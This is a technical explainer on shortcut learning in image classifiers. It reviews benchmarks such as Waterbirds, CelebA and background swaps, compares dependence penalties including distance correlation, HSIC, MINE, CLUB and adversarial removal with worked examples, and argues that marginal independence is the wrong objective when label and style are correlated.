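Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so pretraining on photographs did not prevent the failure. After one pass through the training set, the ERM network correctly classified only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group. After 300 passes it classified all of them correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%, as one would expect if the network first learned the background and then memorised most of the exceptions. The birds themselves are recognisable enough for a network to do better. With early stopping, a network trained to minimise the loss on its worst group, rather than the average loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%.

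Puli and colleagues' warning about weak ERM baselines also applies to Waterbirds. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one pass through the training data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 60.0% with standard settings. Average accuracy across these runs ranged only from 93.8% to 97.3%. The 2023 figure for worst-group accuracy is higher still, at 70.7%. A method that reaches 80% therefore improves on ERM by 9 to 73 points, depending on the baseline.

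The balanced validation set is another advantage that users may not have. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier if the validation images were skewed in the same way as the training images.

A low worst-group accuracy can also result from class imbalance rather than the background. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, so about 1,100 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds. A network may do badly on waterbirds simply because they are the rarer class. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water avoids this problem, because only the background differs.

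### Hair colour and sex in CelebA

CelebA has an unplanned correlation between hair colour, the label, and sex, the style attribute. Blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 0.85%, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

Researchers can paste more waterbirds onto forests to enlarge a test set, but they can't create more blond men or photograph the same person as the other sex. The blond men in CelebA may differ from the blond women in hair length, lighting or the accuracy of their labels. The 41.1% figure shows that the network fails on one group. It plausibly fails because it uses sex as a cue, but the figure alone isn't enough to confirm this.

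Shortcuts can be hard to identify by inspecting the classifier. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) made heatmaps of the image regions that most strongly activated a CelebA classifier. The heatmaps highlighted plausible regions, such as hair, foreheads and eyes, but none made the gender shortcut obvious. Heatmaps are of limited help here because they show where a cue is in the image, and sex has no single location in a face.

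### Swapping backgrounds in natural photographs

Swapping backgrounds allows controlled experiments on natural photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out the objects and pasted each one onto a background from the same class (Mixed-Same), a random class (Mixed-Rand) or the next class in a fixed order (Mixed-Next). Mixed-Next is an inverted test because its backgrounds consistently indicate a wrong class.

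Xiao and colleagues' main measure is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain rough edges from cutting and pasting, so these artefacts don't inflate the difference as they would in a comparison with untouched photographs. The gap was 6–14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. They couldn't explain why the first group relied less on backgrounds. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it.

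Nobody set the strength of the correlation in this dataset, but one can estimate it from how well the background alone predicts the class. Networks trained on images with the objects removed were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the hole left by the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on the background-only images, presumably by using the size of the hole.

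Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, so the gap of 6–22 points better indicates the effect of an arbitrary change of background.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, in which background and class are unrelated, its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points on Mixed-Next. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that contained the right object, so by the standard of stable accuracy, this training removed most of the shortcut. It also lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where backgrounds carry useful information. That drop is a loss unless one counts the background as style, and they note that people use backgrounds too.

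A swap comes closer to testing invariant prediction than group accuracies do, because it leaves the object's pixels unchanged. A gap in average accuracy is still an incomplete test, because changed predictions can cancel out, as they did with the faint digits.

All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so neither the 6–14 points nor the Waterbirds scores measure how far current models depend on background or colour. The more accurate networks had smaller gaps, even though they were also better at classifying backgrounds on their own. Today's large vision and vision-language models might have smaller gaps still, but that prediction extrapolates from much smaller networks.

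The method remains in use. *Inference Dynamics: Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed* (2026) compares Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that show the same object at the same position and scale. It adds a second comparison, with the object on a neutral background, to check that the results don't depend on which scene replaced the original. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses plain black, plain white and random noise as backgrounds to isolate what the object contributes to recognition. Plain backgrounds contain no misleading scene, but they are unlike most photographs, so accuracy could drop because they are unusual. Results that hold across several kinds of replacement are therefore stronger evidence than results from any one kind.

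### Planted correlations and real ones

In Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers chose one style attribute in advance and labelled it on every image. The attribute takes only two values in most of these tests. The main objection to such datasets is that real shortcuts are harder to remove. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues searched for real shortcuts by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. A person then inspected the numbers that best predicted the label. In a set of chest X-rays, COVID patients appeared closer to the scanner than other patients did. In photographs of lemons, close-ups tended to show bad fruit. In a speech dataset, the silence at the start of a recording predicted the label. As far as Müller and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed the lemon shortcut before, and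 researchers can only penalise dependence on an attribute they have noticed.

The makeup of real groups can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds. A method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the standard dataset, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change. Worst-group accuracy is a guaranteed minimum only when the share of birds on each background is the only thing that varies.

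When researchers build a known correlation into a dataset, they can test whether it causes a classifier to fail. Many COVID datasets took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so the patient's position could vary together with the hospital, the equipment and the kind of patient. In Müller and colleagues' reconstructions, changing the number that encoded position could also change how the lungs looked. If a classifier trained on such data fails at a new hospital, any of these differences could be responsible. With coloured digits, researchers can change only the colour. Nam and colleagues' network scored 96.4% when colour was random in training and 50.3% when it matched the digit in 99% of images, so the correlation caused the drop.

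Li and Vasconcelos call their coloured digits contrived, but argue that the problem the digits illustrate is common. In photographs collected from the web, a class can be correlated with certain scenes or objects, and collecting more photographs the same way won't remove the correlation.

The reply is right about causes, but it doesn't show that a remedy for coloured digits will work on X-rays. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues provides limited evidence that a remedy can work in more realistic conditions. They trained a network on CelebA to do well on its worst group, but replaced the labels for sex with labels for wearing lipstick and for four attributes meant as distractions, such as glasses and smiling. Its accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the labels for sex and 37.8% for ERM. An imperfect label for the style attribute can therefore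 be good enough, although lipstick is a close proxy for sex in these photographs and someone still had to know what to look for.

Failure on these datasets is usually more informative than success. A method that can't handle one clean, labelled attribute is unlikely to handle several unlabelled ones, while a method that succeeds may still fail on those. Binary Coloured MNIST is an exception, because its noisy labels make colour a better predictor than digit shape in training. A method can fail there merely because nothing in training indicated that colour was unreliable, and still work on tasks like Waterbirds, where the content is enough to predict the label.

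## How a dependence penalty is computed and trained

Researchers have based dependence penalties on several measures. A low value is much stronger evidence of independence for some measures than for others.

### The penalised loss

Müller and Berens tested several measures with the split into content and style codes described earlier. Applied to the red and green digits, each training step works as follows:

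1. Draw a batch of N images, each labelled with its digit and its ink colour.
2. The encoder turns each image into a content code z₁ and a style code z₂.
3. The two linear classifiers predict the digit from z₁ and the colour from z₂. The average of their losses is the classification loss.
4. A dependence measure D compares the N content codes with the N style codes.
5. Gradient descent updates the encoder and both classifiers to reduce

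loss = classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂).

Dependence is a pattern across many pairs of codes, so D is measured over a batch rather than a single image, and batch size matters. If 5% of the training images are minority examples, a batch of 900 contains 45 of them on average. A batch of 50, the size Müller and Berens used for chest X-rays, contains 2.5 on average, and about one such batch in 13 contains none. In a batch with none, digit and colour match perfectly, so codes that predict them can't look independent.

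The weight λ sets how much predictive information the encoder should give up to reduce dependence. With λ = 0, the scheme is ERM with two classifiers. With a very large λ, the encoder can minimise the penalty by giving every image the same content code, which makes the digit unpredictable. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, measured the effect of a penalty on digits with thin and thick strokes. A penalty based on mutual information lowered digit accuracy from 98.2% to 93.5% on validation images with the training correlation, but raised it from 79.3% to 94.2% on images with the inverted correlation. Anyone who tunes λ for accuracy on images with the training correlation will therefore tend to set it too low. A good λ for one dependence measure is also a poor guide to the right λ for another, because the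 measures have different scales.

A penalty on two codes affects the style attribute only indirectly. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, z₁ is also independent of anything computed from z₂, including the second classifier's prediction of the colour. But z₁ may still contain information about the true colour in cases where that prediction is wrong. In Müller and Berens's X-rays, a separate classifier predicted the patient's sex from most methods' style codes with only about 90% accuracy, so z₁ could still contain some information about sex.

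Other methods avoid the gap by penalising dependence between the content code and the recorded attribute itself. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Infomin Learning*, write this objective as L(f(X); Y) + β · I(f(X); T), where f(X) is the code, Y the label, T the unwanted attribute and β corresponds to λ. All the measures below work in either form, and each has a version that measures dependence separately within each class.

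### Distance correlation

If two codes are dependent, the distances between images in one code usually tell something about the distances in the other. *Distance correlation* uses this fact. Let aᵢⱼ be the distance between the content codes of images i and j. Centre the table of distances by subtracting the mean of row i and the mean of column j from each entry and adding back the mean of the whole table. Call the result Aᵢⱼ, and calculate Bᵢⱼ from the style codes in the same way. Then

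dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( (1/N²) · Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ )

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂) ).

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is zero if and only if the codes are independent, provided it is computed on the full distribution rather than a sample.

Four images are enough to illustrate the formula. Each code is a single number, and the content codes are (0, 0, 1, 1). Images with the same code are at distance 0, and images with different codes are at distance 1. The distance table has a mean of 0.5 overall and in every row and column, so A is −0.5 for pairs with the same content code and +0.5 for other pairs.

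If the style codes are also (0, 0, 1, 1), B equals A. All 16 products are 0.25, so every dCov is √0.25 = 0.5 and the distance correlation is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

If the style codes are (0, 1, 0, 1), every combination of content and style occurs once. For the first image, the products with images 1 to 4 are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, which sum to zero. The products for each of the other images also sum to zero, so the distance correlation is 0.

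Distance correlation needs no additional network, but it compares every pair of images, so its computation grows with the square of the number of images. Its main weakness is that it overestimates dependence in small samples. In a batch of two images, it equals 1 whenever both codes differ between the images. The estimate can also be too high in large samples. Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, applied it to 5,000 computer-generated pictures of teapots, with the teapot's outline as content and its colour as style. Colour was independent of pose, but the distance correlation was 0.17. It rose to 0.53 when they replaced two of the three colour values with the angles that determine the outline. A penalty of 0.17 can therefore occur even when there is no dependence left to remove.

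Liu and colleagues also warn that the value can be close to zero because one code contains everything and the other only noise. The colour classifier in step 3 makes this less likely, since it can't predict colour from noise.

### HSIC

The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) replaces distances with similarities. It uses a *kernel*, a function k that gives the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−|u − v|² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Let K̃ᵢⱼ be the similarities between content codes, centred in the same way as the distances, and L̃ᵢⱼ those between style codes. Then

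HSIC = (1/N²) · Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ.

With a Gaussian kernel, the HSIC of the full distribution is also zero exactly when the codes are independent. With σ = 1, the similarity of 0 and 1 is about 0.61. The HSIC of the four images is then 0.039 when each image's two codes are identical, and 0 when every combination of codes occurs once.

HSIC takes about as much compute as distance correlation but requires choosing a kernel, which is why Liu and colleagues preferred distance correlation. With a fixed kernel, the encoder can reduce the penalty just by shrinking its codes. For example, if it divides two identical codes by ten to get (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), their HSIC is only 0.000006. The codes still contain as much information as before, and a classifier can compensate by making its weights ten times larger. Setting the kernel width σ from the typical distance in each batch prevents this. Distance correlation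 doesn't have this problem because dividing a code by ten changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) also uses kernels, but it measures whether two sets of points have the same distribution. Müller and Berens apply it to the content codes and the style codes in a batch. In words, their formula is

MMD = average similarity among content codes + average similarity among style codes − 2 · average similarity between content codes and style codes.

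The first two averages leave out each point's similarity to itself. In the four-image example, let c be the similarity of 0 and 1. Both codes contain two zeros and two ones, whichever style code one uses, so the first two averages are (1 + 2c)/3 each and the third is (1 + c)/2. The total is (c − 1)/3, or −0.13 for the Gaussian kernel above, in both cases:

| Content codes | Style codes | Distance correlation | HSIC | MMD between the two codes |
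|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.039 | −0.13 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

This use of MMD can't distinguish complete dependence from independence, because the formula ignores which content code and which style code came from the same image. Shuffling the style codes among the images would destroy any dependence but leave the MMD unchanged.

The penalty can also be large when the codes are independent, as with style codes of (5, 6, 5, 6), whose distribution is very different from that of the content codes. Minimising the penalty makes the two distributions alike, and making the codes identical minimises it. The formula also requires codes of the same length, because it compares content codes directly with style codes.

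Müller and Berens found that this penalty separated content from style poorly. They suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the penalty, as they define it, doesn't measure dependence.

MMD does measure dependence when it compares the content codes of red images with those of green images, because the two groups have the same distribution exactly when the content code is independent of colour. For example, if four images have content codes (0, 0, 1, 1) and the first two are red and the last two green, the red codes are {0, 0} and the green codes are {1, 1}. Counting each point's similarity to itself, the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2c ≈ 0.79, where c is the similarity between codes 0 and 1. If the colours alternate, both groups are {0, 1} and the MMD is 0. This version needs colour labels, and an attribute with a few distinct values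 so that each group contains enough images. HSIC is also a valid use of MMD, since it equals the squared MMD between the real pairs of codes and randomly shuffled pairs.

### MINE and the trouble with lower bounds

Mutual information has no simple formula for codes with an unknown distribution, so researchers train a second network to estimate it. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the best-known method, MINE. It rests on the Donsker–Varadhan formula,

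I(z₁; z₂) = max over T of { E_real[T(z₁, z₂)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(z₁, z₂)] }.

T is any function that assigns a score to a pair of codes. The first average is over real pairs, in which both codes come from the same image. The second is over shuffled pairs, which combine one image's content code with another image's style code. A function that scores real pairs high and shuffled pairs low has detected dependence. MINE uses a neural network for T and trains it to maximize the expression.

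For the identical codes in the four-image example, real pairs always match and shuffled pairs match half the time. If T gives a score of t when the two codes match and 0 when they don't, the estimate is t − ln((eᵗ + 1)/2). It is 0 for t = 0, 0.38 for t = 1 and 0.57 for t = 2. As t grows, it approaches the true value of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is one bit in natural-logarithm units. No choice of T can make the estimate exceed the true value, so the estimate is a *lower bound*. An untrained network that gives every pair the same score produces an estimate of zero, even though the codes are identical.

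A lower bound is useful for increasing mutual information, since the true value is at least as high as the estimate. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the true value is low. An estimate of 0.01 is compatible with a true value of 0.69. The encoder can reduce the estimate by removing information or by rearranging it so that the current T no longer detects it, and both lower the loss equally. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) reject lower bounds for minimisation on these grounds in *CLUB*.

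Belghazi and colleagues prove that the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value if the network used for T is large enough and has enough samples. However, *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) notes that their bound on the number of samples needed ignores the error due to a network's limited size. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes a trade-off in which a more flexible network can represent a better T but is harder to fit reliably from limited data. The inequality also holds only with unlimited samples, so a network that overfits a batch can overestimate dependence.

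Small batches also bias MINE's gradients and make its estimates vary widely. The bias arises because the formula takes the logarithm of an average, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce it with a moving average over recent batches. *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (2022) describes a later estimator, SMILE, as a response to the variance.

MINE can still work well when T gets enough training. Müller and Berens updated T on many batches for every update of the encoder, and MINE was among their best methods at removing style from the content code. The extra updates make training slow. On digits, their MINE network took 501 minutes to converge on one graphics card, compared with 6 minutes for distance correlation and 1 minute for ERM. On chest X-rays, the times were 52, 14 and 6 minutes.

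### CLUB, an upper bound under one condition

Cheng and colleagues proposed an *upper bound*, which is the right kind of bound for minimisation. If the bound is small, the true mutual information must be small too. Their measure, CLUB, uses the probability p(z₂ | z₁) of a style code given a content code:

CLUB(z₁; z₂) = E_real[ln p(z₂ | z₁)] − E_shuffled[ln p(z₂ | z₁)].

The penalty measures how much better the content code predicts the style code of its own image than that of a random image. Cheng and colleagues prove that the penalty is never below the mutual information between the two codes, and that it equals the mutual information exactly when the codes are independent.

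The bound can be loose. Suppose one code is the digit and the other is the ink colour from the thousand images. Given the digit, the usual colour has probability 0.95 and the other colour has probability 0.05. The digit appears with its usual colour in 95% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, so CLUB is 0.45 · log₂(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 1.91 bits, whereas the mutual information is 0.71 bits. If every digit had its usual colour, CLUB would be infinite and the mutual information would be only 1 bit.

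A penalty can tolerate a loose bound, but needing to know p(z₂ | z₁) is a bigger problem. This probability is unknown for two codes learned from images, so a network q must approximate it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If q's output does not depend on the content code, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero, however dependent the codes are. An untrained T in MINE fails in the same way.

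The CLUB estimate remains an upper bound if the distribution implied by q is at least as close to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. Otherwise, its error is smaller than ε if q is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the true conditional probability. The encoder changes with every update, so training has to alternate between improving q and improving the encoder to keep q accurate. CLUB compares each image with all others in a batch of N, so the computation grows with N². A faster version compares each image with one random other image, which makes the computation grow only with N but the estimate noisier.

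Cheng and colleagues compared both estimators on simulated data with a known mutual information, in batches of 64. MINE's estimates were mostly too low and CLUB's too high, as the theory predicts. They also trained networks on labelled images from one collection, with a penalty on the dependence between a content code and a code for the collection, and tested them on another collection. Test accuracy was higher with CLUB than with MINE for all six pairs of collections, by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of how much information about the collection remained in the content code.

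### An adversary with gradient reversal

Adversarial training needs only one code. A second classifier, the *adversary*, tries to predict the colour from the content code, while the encoder tries to make it fail. The encoder and the digit classifier minimise

digit loss − λ · colour loss,

and the adversary minimises the colour loss.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary lets one ordinary training step train both. The layer leaves the code unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The step therefore updates the adversary to predict colour better and the encoder to make colour harder to predict.

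The adversary's loss also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and colour, as Chen and colleagues point out. If half the images are red, the uncertainty about colour is one bit. If the adversary's average loss is 0.8 bits, the code contains at least 0.2 bits about colour. An adversary that guesses has a loss of one bit, so the lower bound is zero. A weak adversary can therefore make a code seem to contain no information about colour even when it does.

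The encoder may also overshoot by making the adversary confidently wrong, which raises the colour loss above one bit. If the adversary classifies every red digit as green and every green digit as red, the code still contains the colour in full. Accuracy far below 50% is therefore as much a sign of remaining colour information as accuracy far above 50%.

The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Additional network | Cost for a batch of N | How it can mislead |
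|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | None | N² | Too high in small batches |
| HSIC | None | N² | Falls when the codes shrink, if the kernel is fixed |
| MINE | Scores pairs of codes | N, plus training the network | Too low if the network is weak, and varies widely |
| CLUB | Predicts one code from the other | N² or N, plus training the network | Too low if the network is weak |
| Adversary | Predicts the style attribute | N, plus training the network | Too low if the adversary is weak |

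### Information that the adversary misses

An adversary can fail to detect colour even when the content code fully determines it. Suppose the code is 0 for two red images, and −1 and 1 for two green images. If the adversary is a logistic regression, its best weight is zero, because any other weight improves the prediction for one green image and worsens it equally for the other. It then gives every image a 50% probability of being red and sends the encoder a gradient of zero. A classifier that checks whether the code is 0 identifies the colour of every image, and distance correlation also detects the dependence, with a value of 0.67.

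Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that information also remains when the adversary is a neural network. They trained an encoder on tweets to predict whether the tweet's emojis had been positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age group from the code. Race was estimated from the writer's location and words. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

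During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, which suggested that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its codes. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. In the setting with sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker reached 56.0%. With 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. The attacker beat the adversary in the other settings as well:

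| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training thus removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first setting, but less than a fifth of it for gender. The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in both, so it couldn't be used to tell which code retained less information about its attribute. The remaining information may be small, since an accuracy of 56% on a balanced attribute implies only that the code contains at least 0.01 bits about it. The true amount could be higher, because a better attacker might be more accurate.

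Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary, with mixed results. Larger adversaries helped for gender and age but not reliably for race. A larger λ sometimes helped, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two increased it to 57.4%. The encoder could not learn the main task with ten adversaries. Restarting the adversary at intervals and adding layers to it did not help.

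They also made race correlate with sentiment in the training tweets, the situation that produces shortcuts. They tested the attacker on balanced data so that it couldn't infer race from sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% after ordinary training and 60.6% after adversarial training. Larger adversaries worked less well, leaving accuracy at 63.8% to 69.4%, and using five adversaries lowered it only to 58.6%.

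The attacker can probably recover race where the adversary fails because the adversary has to learn from a code that keeps changing. Whenever the adversary learns a pattern that reveals race, the encoder changes that pattern, and the adversary has to learn another. The attacker trains on a frozen code, so it has time to learn the patterns that remain. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the encoder and adversary had overfitted the training tweets together, leaving the codes clean for those tweets only. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest, and accuracy was still 58.1% to 64.3%.

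In more recent image experiments by Müller and Berens, adversarial training also left some information in the content code. A nearest-neighbour classifier could still use the code to predict stroke width with 59% accuracy, the sex of X-ray patients with 69% and an artificial noise pattern in retinal scans with 76%. With ERM, the accuracies were 80%, 85% and 84%, and chance is 50%. For the retinal scans, adversarial training still raised the AUROC on inverted test data from 74% to 93%.

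MINE also minimises a lower bound, but it left much less style in the same experiments, with 48% to 53% for the three attributes. Its estimator was trained more, which may explain much of the difference. If so, the strength of this second network matters more in practice than whether its estimate is an upper or a lower bound.

Chen and colleagues try to avoid weak adversaries by replacing the adversary network with a calculation. They project the code and the attribute onto random directions, apply cubic polynomials to the results, and solve an eigenvalue problem to find the combinations that correlate most strongly. This gives the exact answer in one step, so there is no adversary to undertrain. In the example with codes of 0, −1 and 1, the squared term would reveal the colour. The method can still miss a pattern that cubic polynomials of the chosen projections can't express, though using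 new random directions in every batch makes this less likely.

Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking every adversarially trained encoder with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. If the attacker can predict the attribute from the code, that proves the attribute is still there, but an attacker that fails may have missed it. Müller and Berens's content codes contained just two numbers, so a nearest-neighbour classifier could search them thoroughly, but it could miss much more in a code with hundreds of numbers.

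## Why marginal independence is the wrong demand when label and style are correlated

A penalty on the dependence between two codes is smallest when the codes are independent over the whole training set. If label and style are correlated in that set, a code that captures label perfectly and a code that captures style perfectly can't be independent, so the penalty pushes the encoder away from learning them.

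### Two correct codes must be dependent

In the thousand red and green digits, a content code that identifies the digit shares at least 0.71 bits of information with the ink colour. A correct style code determines that colour, so the two codes are dependent.

Funke and colleagues state this as a proposition about two attributes s₁ and s₂ with codes z₁ and z₂. If I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(zₖ; sₖ) < H(sₖ) for at least one k. H(sₖ) is the entropy of the attribute, so at least one code fails to identify its attribute completely. Their proof breaks down the information shared by all four variables in two ways and derives a contradiction. A shorter proof uses only the fact that functions of independent variables are independent:

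1. Suppose both codes identify their attributes completely. Then s₁ is a function of z₁, and s₂ is a function of z₂.
2. Suppose also that z₁ and z₂ are independent. Then s₁ and s₂ are independent too.
3. But I(s₁; s₂) > 0, so they are dependent. At least one of the two suppositions must be false.

The proof holds for any encoder, however it is trained, so a larger network doesn't help. A more accurate dependence measure doesn't help either, because it enforces the same condition more strictly.

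For the digits, one can calculate the penalty on two perfect codes. The content code is 0 for a three and 1 for an eight, and the style code is 0 for red and 1 for green. In the distance-correlation formula, each pair of images contributes +0.25 if both are majority examples or both are minority examples, and −0.25 if one is of each kind. Pairs of the same kind make up 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of all pairs, so the average is 0.25 · (0.905 − 0.095) = 0.2025. Its square root is 0.45, and dividing by 0.5 gives a distance correlation of 0.9.

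For codes with two values, distance correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient. The formula for that coefficient in *smartcor* (2026) uses the four cell counts and gives the same result: (475 · 475 − 25 · 25) / (500 · 500) = 0.9. The distance correlation would be 1 if both codes contained only the colour, so the right answer incurs nine tenths of the penalty for a complete shortcut.

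The proposition doesn't determine which code is imperfect. The content code can remain perfect if the style code becomes pure noise, but then the penalty no longer keeps colour out of the content code. The content code must be independent of the colour if the style code determines the colour, or if the penalty uses the recorded colour directly.

### At most 55% accuracy on the thousand digits

Suppose a classifier's predictions are independent of colour, so that it labels the same share q of red and green images "three". Threes make up 95% of the red images and 5% of the green ones, and the rest are eights. If q is between 0.05 and 0.95, the best possible accuracy on red images is q + 0.05, reached when the classifier labels only threes "three" and gets all the eights right. The best on green images is 1.05 − q, reached when it finds all the threes and labels only eights "eight". The average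 of the two is 0.55 for any q in this range, and lower outside it.

So no classifier that meets the condition can get more than 55% of the training images right. A classifier that uses only the strokes can get 100% right, but it then violates the condition because it labels 95% of red images "three" and only 5% of green ones.

A content code with three values reaches the limit:

| Code value | Red threes | Red eights | Green threes | Green eights |
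|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| C | 450 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

Each value occurs equally often in red and green, so the code is independent of colour. It identifies the digit in 100 images and gives no information about it in the other 900. Guessing is right for half of those 900, which brings the total to 550 correct answers.

The encoder has to use the ink to produce this code. It gives every green three the value A but gives 450 of the 475 red threes the value C, so repainting a green three in red would usually change its code. An encoder that ignored the ink could satisfy marginal independence only by giving threes and eights the same distribution of codes, and its accuracy would be 50%. Marginal independence therefore rules out a useful code based on strokes alone, and this code is five points above chance because it treats the two inks differently.

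Any classifier that reaches 55% gets all 50 minority examples right (m = 100%) but only 500 of the 950 majority examples (M = 52.6%). It would score 76.3% on a balanced test set and 97.6% on an inverted one, in which 95% of images have the unusual pairing. Testing only on the inverted set would therefore hide its failure on nearly half of the majority examples.

Funke and colleagues found a similar reversal in photographs. They trained networks to recognise two attributes, sex and smiling, on a subset of CelebA in which the two had a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of faces the networks got wrong on validation images with the same correlation:

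| | Women not smiling (common) | Men smiling (common) | Women smiling (rare) | Men not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Marginal penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |

The penalty moved most of the errors from the rare combinations of label and style to the common ones. If all four combinations count equally, the average error is about 23% without the penalty and 22% with it. The network with the penalty did well on data with the opposite correlation, but Funke and colleagues don't count this as success because the network did poorly on data like the training set.

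### A regression with an exact solution

A network can do badly because its training went wrong or because its objective was wrong. To separate these causes, Funke and colleagues analysed a linear problem where they could calculate the exact best solution for each objective.

The task is to estimate two numerical attributes, s₁ and s₂, from noisy measurements x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂. In training, the attributes follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The noise terms are independent of everything else. Each prediction is a multiple of one code, and each code is a weighted sum of the two measurements. *Variance explained* is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the attributes.

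| | No penalty | Marginal independence | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of s₁ | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 0.91x₁ |
| Variance explained, correlation 0.8 (training) | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Variance explained, correlation 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| Variance explained, correlation −0.8 | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.9% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same equations. Two details in the paper need correcting. It gives the noise variance as 0.01, which would make the first training figure 99.0%, but a variance of 0.1 reproduces the published results. It also gives the conditional solution as x₁, which would explain 90.0% of the variance. The published 90.9% requires multiplying x₁ by 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 to allow for the noise.

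Without a penalty, the best prediction of s₁ also uses x₂, because in training x₂ is a second, indirect measurement of s₁ that helps average out the noise. When the correlation disappears, x₂ adds only error. This is a rational shortcut, like relying on the ink when the digit labels are noisy.

Making the codes marginally independent requires removing the correlation between the measurements x₁ and x₂. Their sum x₁ + x₂ and difference x₁ − x₂ are already uncorrelated, but the sum varies much more in training. The marginal solution shrinks the sum and stretches the difference until both vary equally, then recombines them into two codes. When predicting s₁, this solution gives x₂ a weight of −0.46, so it still depends on the other attribute, more strongly than the solution without a penalty and in the opposite direction.

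When there is no noise and s₁ and s₂ are both 1, a common combination, the prediction of s₁ is 0.95 without a penalty, 0.61 under marginal independence and 0.91 under conditional independence. If s₂ is −1 instead, a rare combination, the predictions are 0.67, 1.53 and 0.91. Only the conditional solution gives the same prediction of s₁ whatever the value of s₂.

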